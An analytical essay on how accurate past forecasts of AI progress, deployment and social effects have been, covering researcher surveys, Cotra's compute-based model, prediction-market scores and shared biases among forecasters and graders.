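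He may have graded at least one of his predictions too harshly. He had expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025, and he judged this too optimistic. By then, several chatbots could draw on earlier conversations, though he wants something closer to human memory.

Most of his predictions are "no earlier than" dates, so someone who answered "not before 2027" for every item would have done almost as well so far. His "by" dates are a harder test, and they have held up less well. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, and now accepts that this won't happen in time.

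### The review behind the coin-flip claim

The National Science and Technology Council's remark that forecasts beyond ten years were rarely better than coin flips came from a 2012 review by Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy. She prepared it for the US Defense Department, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). She and three co-workers then published a related study in a journal.

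*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones, and quantitative methods did better than opinion. Experts best predicted whether something would happen, while quantitative methods best predicted when.

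The result is hard to interpret because nobody assigned those methods at random. A forecaster can extend a trend only where somebody has measured one, as with the speed of computer chips. People forecasting a wholly new invention usually have to rely on opinion, and their question is also harder. Quantitative methods could therefore look better even if they did nothing to improve accuracy. The researchers also had to interpret many forecasts before they could grade them, especially those from government documents.

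Other reviews have found very different success rates, so the coin-flip result does not hold for long-range forecasting in general. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a hundred innovations that two futurists had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computers and communications did. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 as "quite high".

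The Council used it awkwardly in any case, because by that standard its own 20-year forecast about human-level machines deserved little confidence.

### Later contests on shared questions

In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity gave 169 subject experts and superforecasters the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

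On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters. The institute looked at forecasts for three language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. For the Olympiad gold, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

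The experts' advantage on AI may have more to do with optimism than insight. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, and AI did progress rapidly in those years.

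Neither group's typical member beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favored these rules. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it didn't outperform the trend rule.

More recent evidence also points to underestimates. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the institute's late 2025 survey of a panel about a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though one reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

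Metaculus has a longer record on AI. In 2023 its staff scored the site's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions, partly to answer a claim that they were "near chance". The critics' figure of 0.237 (lower is better) came from a smaller set of questions. On all 64, the users' median forecast scored 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to users with good records scored 0.182. On 88 questions about amounts and dates, scored on a comparable scale, the median got 0.096 and the weighted version 0.103. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.172.

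Metaculus is right that these scores are better than ignorance, but always saying 50% is a weak opponent. If 30% of the yes-or-no questions ended in a yes, for example, someone who said 30% every time would score

$$0.3 \times (1-0.3) = 0.21$$

and match the users' median without knowing anything about any single question. The site also averages each forecast over the whole time a question is open, including the last days, when the answer may be nearly known. A score of 0.207 under those conditions says nothing about forecasting ten years ahead.

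### Forecasts from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built the best-known forecast of human-level AI from trends in computing. She estimated how many operations it might take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain. She then estimated how quickly developers' resources would grow. In simplified form, the wait is

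$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{operations needed} \div \text{operations available})}{\log_{10}(\text{growth factor per year})}$$

Cotra's central date was in the 2050s, so nobody can grade it yet, but we can check the growth rates behind it. Scott Alexander does this in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 for a later version of the model. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, which few people foresaw in 2020. She was far too low on algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same result with fewer operations. She assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%.

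Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Suppose the gap to human-level AI was a trillionfold in 2020. Closing it would take

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress on a broad, loosely defined goal would be slower than on a single test. The unadjusted trend would also have been too low, but less so. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

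The episode is a mixed result for quantitative forecasting. Crox put the newer growth rates into the later model and got a date of about 2030 for human-level AI, so one poorly measured input can move a forecast by many years. But because Cotra had published her assumptions, other people could find and correct the mistake, which they couldn't do with a survey response that gave only a year, such as "2061".

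### Benchmarks, deployment and social effects

A survey about 2025 allows a comparison between different types of question. Epoch AI analysed forecasts by 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
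| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The best-supported method for forecasting benchmark scores is to extend the measured trend and take the median of many forecasters' predictions. This was nearly exact for FrontierMath but too low for Cybench. The evidence for this method covers only forecasts made about a year ahead. Over three years, the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both assigned too low a probability to the progress that occurred.

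Deployment is harder to forecast. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. Their starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Of the 80% confidence ranges that respondents gave for revenue, only 58% contained the actual figure. The companies' forecasts for driverless cars were too optimistic. Brooks did better on those by starting from the speed of earlier technologies, but that is one forecaster's record, mostly with machines. Nobody has shown that a single method works for both software and machines.

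For effects on jobs, a little evidence suggests that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections from past trends did better than automation-risk scores. For most other social effects, no method has a tested record. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected more than three times the actual level of public concern about technology. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's models would reach the company's "high" danger level for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI judged that the models did reach it. A few questions like these aren't enough to show which method is best.

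There is no evidence on which method works for forecasting human-level AI or human extinction, and knowing who forecasts well over short periods doesn't yet help. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the 2022 participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, it found almost no correlation.

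## Which errors did the forecasts share?

Taking the median of many forecasts partly cancels out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that all the forecasters share. Critics have accused AI forecasters of several shared errors, and the evidence for these ranges from strong to thin.

### Tasks and occupations

The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). Others first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people (full automation of labour, or FAOL). The combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061 and of FAOL by 2138.

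AI Impacts points out that this order is logically impossible. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines can do it once they have mastered the slowest one. If machines master task $i$ in year $T_i$, and $J$ is the set of tasks that belong to some occupation, then

$$T_{\text{FAOL}} = \max_{i \in J} T_i \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } i} T_i = T_{\text{HLMI}}$$

FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 77 years later. Other answers were also inconsistent. People who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, but said machines would need 50 years to be able to do an AI researcher's job. They expected all occupations to be automated in 90 years, but said an occupation they had picked as one of the last to be automated would take 100.

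The best objection is that respondents may have understood the two questions differently. Grace and colleagues discuss this in their account of the 2023 survey, where the gap was still 69 years. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also have thought about physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when automation would be adopted despite the instruction to consider feasibility. Thinking about specific jobs may also have changed their expectations.

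These explanations could account for part of the gap, but they don't make 2061 a better summary of researchers' opinions than 2138. Respondents also seem not to have known how unsettled the question was. Their forecasts of when HLMI would exist varied enormously, yet more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about it.

### Years and percentages

Forecasts also depended on whether respondents answered with a year or a probability. Those who named a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while those who gave a probability for 40 years said 30%. (The second group's question was meant to say 50 years but contained a typo.) AI Impacts concluded that people consistently give later forecasts when they answer in probabilities.

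Levermore disputed that the probability version consistently gave later forecasts. He checked ten of the survey's ten-year forecasts and found that this version gave a later forecast for five, the same one for three and an earlier one for two.

The 15 milestones with a median of exactly ten years allow a fuller check. The respondents who answered in percentages gave less than 50% for seven of them, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. Leaving out the ties, the percentages implied a later date for seven of ten milestones. Ten flips of a fair coin would give at least seven heads about one time in six, so this is only weak evidence of a bias.

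The effect looks stronger for distant events. The two groups agreed on the ten-year forecast for truck drivers, but one gave a 50% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job within 50 years and the other gave 10%. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form of question produces more accurate forecasts.

### Always the same distance away

The writer Charles Platt observed that AI forecasts tend to put the great breakthrough about 30 years after the forecast is made. Alexander looked for this pattern by comparing the 2016 survey with its 2022 repeat. If forecasters had a particular date in mind and learned nothing new, the date should have stayed the same. If they only had a feeling about how far away a task was, the date should have been six years later in the 2022 survey.

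The median milestone date shifted later by three years, halfway between the two. The average shifted later by only about one year, because the dates for the Putnam math competition, proving publishable theorems and writing a bestseller shifted much earlier.

| Task | 2016 median date | 2022 median date | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group images into new classes | Late 2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
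| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-grade history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain moves in any game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | 2026 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | Late 2021 | 2027 | Not shown |

The 2022 respondents gave future dates for the first three tasks, which machines had already done. Alexander wondered whether these were trick questions, since people may assume a survey about the future covers only things that haven't happened. But respondents did no better on the five milestones that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

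A habit like this can make a forecast's accuracy depend on when researchers are surveyed. Suppose they describe any moderately hard problem as seven years away. They would predict 2023 in a 2016 survey and 2029 in a 2022 survey. If a machine solved the problem in 2023, the first forecast would be exactly right and the second six years late, even though the researchers knew no more about the problem in 2016 than in 2022.

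The 2016 survey may have had this kind of luck. The median answer was exactly five or ten years for 19 of its 32 milestones, and ChatGPT was released six and a half years after the survey. In the 2022 survey, 22 of the 32 medians were exactly five or ten years. Such round numbers suggest that respondents were giving a general impression, although careful forecasters round their answers too.

However, a constant distance can be perfectly rational. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited, the point at which its chance reaches 50% is always

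$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

away until it happens. Some dates also had to move. Laundry-folding was overdue by 2022, so any sensible forecaster would have given it a later date. And the date for HLMI didn't follow the pattern, since it hardly moved when a constant distance would have made it 2067. None of this explains why people expected machines to need five more years to win at poker.

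Results since Alexander wrote have made the comparison less one-sided. The 2016 date was closer for 11 of the 13 milestones that machines have clearly met, but counting only met milestones favours whichever survey gave earlier dates. The 2016 dates for laundry and Lego have passed without a clear success, while the 2022 dates have not yet arrived. The 2022 respondents' forecast for the Putnam was also far better. Luck with timing probably explains some of the 2016 survey's early success, but how much is unknown.

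### Ninety-five older predictions

Even before these surveys, people suspected that forecasters always put AI the same number of years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. These dates often differed by fifty years or more.

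The predictions most often placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that new predictions probably suffered from the same errors as old ones.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert made it. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

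The clustering of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead mostly held up in Armstrong's new analysis, which appears in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Of all the predictions, 36% fell in that range. The share was 54% for researchers working specifically on general AI but only 27% for other AI researchers, so the clustering was much weaker in the field as a whole.

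These data have two further problems as a basis for judging experts. A prediction can't fail until its date has passed, so a collection of failed predictions compiled by 2012 contains no long-range forecasts from recent decades. It would over-represent short-range forecasts even if forecasters had no bias towards them. The collection also consists mainly of public statements, and people who think AI is near have more reason to make one. AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later than voluntary public statements did. Armstrong's method counted a whole survey as one prediction, which gave little weight to the more cautious majority.

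The same data count against another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI would be.

### Several reports, few sources

In 2016, White House reports, academic papers and newspapers gave similar numbers largely because they drew on the same few studies, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it might have seemed.

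The National Science and Technology Council quoted a 2040 date for general AI from Müller and Bostrom, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Council also warned that AI forecasts have a poor record, citing *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Armstrong worked at the same institute, as did three of the five people who reported the 2016 survey. That survey adapted Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Walsh's survey used their definition unchanged.

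The surveys still had largely different respondents, and there is no sign that the institute influenced their answers. But the surveys asked the question in the same way, so any confusion this caused could appear in all of them.

The forecasts about jobs were less independent. In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President quoted estimates of 9% and 47% and presented its own wage bands. All of these derived from Frey and Osborne's judgements about 70 occupations. The Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne worked, then announced that the White House had used their research. TechRadar's *Almost half of all US jobs could be taken over* presented the 47% as part of a new report for the White House. The article named Frey and Osborne, but someone who read only the headline could easily have thought the government had made its own estimate.

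Statisticians have a simple formula for how much evidence is lost in this way. If $n$ equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With five reports and an invented correlation of 0.8, this is about 1.2. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but for the automation studies it was probably high.

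The officials could reasonably cite the best-known research, and the Council called the dates for general AI highly uncertain. It was mostly the readers who mistook repetition for confirmation.

### Which work would be hardest

Forecasters also tended to expect machines to take over routine and physical work before writing, programming and mathematics. The clearest example was the White House's forecast that low-paid workers would be most affected. Respondents to the 2016 survey similarly expected the jobs of truck drivers and shop staff to be fully automated before those of surgeons and AI researchers.

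The survey's milestones fit the pattern less well. Respondents thought that simple programming, Lego assembly and the five-kilometre race would all take ten years, so they didn't expect every physical task to come first. Their clearest mistake was about advanced mathematics.

The assumption was based partly on past experience. The White House economists noted that since the 1970s computers had mostly replaced routine work and made highly educated workers more productive. They expected AI to continue this recent trend, even though their own report described how nineteenth-century machines had done the reverse, replacing skilled craftsmen with less-skilled workers. The recent trend had come from software that followed explicit rules, which AI that learned from examples did not need.

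The belief that every task needed its own method pushed forecasts in the same direction. Someone who thinks essays, programs and proofs each require separate research will naturally expect the ones people find hardest to take the longest. When one method works for all three, training data and quick feedback matter more than how hard people find the task.

This was a reasonable belief in 2016, but the expectation about mathematics lasted longer. Planned Obsolescence describes a contest in mid-2021, after GPT-3 had appeared, in which skilled forecasters predicted AI scores on a test of difficult math problems from school competitions. They expected the best model to get about 13% right by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the contest, had expected even slower progress than the forecasters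 did.

Even in 2023, computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, when researchers named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could fully take over. Many of them may have been thinking of their own jobs. They could still be right about whole occupations, because a mathematician or programmer also has to decide which problems are worth solving. But they also expected AI to be able to wire a new house five years before it could prove theorems fit for top journals, an order that now looks very unlikely.

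### Mistakes made by the graders

People who judge forecasts can also share errors, most easily by remembering only the famous failures. The Council supported its warning about excessive optimism with two real examples, Herbert Simon's forecast for chess and the early hopes for machine translation. But bold claims get more attention than cautious ones, so a list of remembered forecasts will contain too many bold ones. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, raised this concern about AI predictions.

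Overcorrecting for optimism can be as bad as the optimism itself. Simon's ten-year forecast took forty years to come true. Someone who applied the same factor of four to the 2016 survey would have moved the date by which AI had an even chance of writing simple Python code from 2026 to 2056, but AI did it in 2021. AI Impacts once thought that experts' forecasts of human-level AI were probably too early, perhaps by decades, because optimists are more likely to enter the field. That may be true of some experts, but the later evidence gives little reason to push every date back.

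Hindsight causes a different problem, because people's memories of what they expected can change once they know what happened. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying in 2023 that he had expected anything like a human mind to take "hundreds of years". His surprise was no doubt genuine, but he was recalling an earlier opinion. A dated forecast from 2016 is better evidence, even if its author would now interpret it differently.

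Vague wording in forecasts lets graders introduce their own opinions. Armstrong had to decide whether "during this century" meant a range or a deadline, a choice that can change the predicted date by decades. Levermore counted ten milestones as met by 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

The effect of such decisions on a Brier score depends on the forecast. If a grader changes a verdict from "not met" to "met", the penalty for a forecast of probability $p$ changes by

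$$(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1-2p$$

The verdict on a doubtful case doesn't affect the score of a 50% forecast, but at 10%, a yes instead of a no adds 0.8 to the score, which raises the average over 32 tasks by 0.025. Doubtful cases therefore matter most where the forecasters were most confident. Graders who know the forecasts may unintentionally favour or penalise the forecasters in those cases. Using several judges who haven't seen the probabilities would be safer.

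### Too early or too late?

The forecasts of capability had no overall bias toward dates that were too early or too late. The 2016 survey was roughly right about how many tasks machines would master in ten years, but its dates were too late for mathematics and much of language, and too early for laundry and Lego. The dates for human-level AI may prove too late, but nobody can count them as errors yet.

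Forecasts of deployment had large errors in both directions. Car companies and ministers predicted driverless vehicles years too early. Participants in the 2017 workshop expected conversational assistants to be everywhere by about 2032, which was roughly a decade too late.

Forecasts of social effects were more often too early or too large. Forrester's forecast of job losses by 2021 was far too high, and the people who bet on a deepfake scandal in 2018 lost. Many of the misuses that researchers warned about in 2018 became common only after the five-year period the warnings covered. But Steven Mnuchin's claim that AI wouldn't take American jobs for at least 50 years was wrong in the other direction.

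In all three kinds of forecast, people tended to predict dates that were too early for machines that move through the physical world and too late for software that works with text. But general-purpose language models account for most of the forecasts that were too late, so the pattern is a poor reason to move every other AI forecast earlier.
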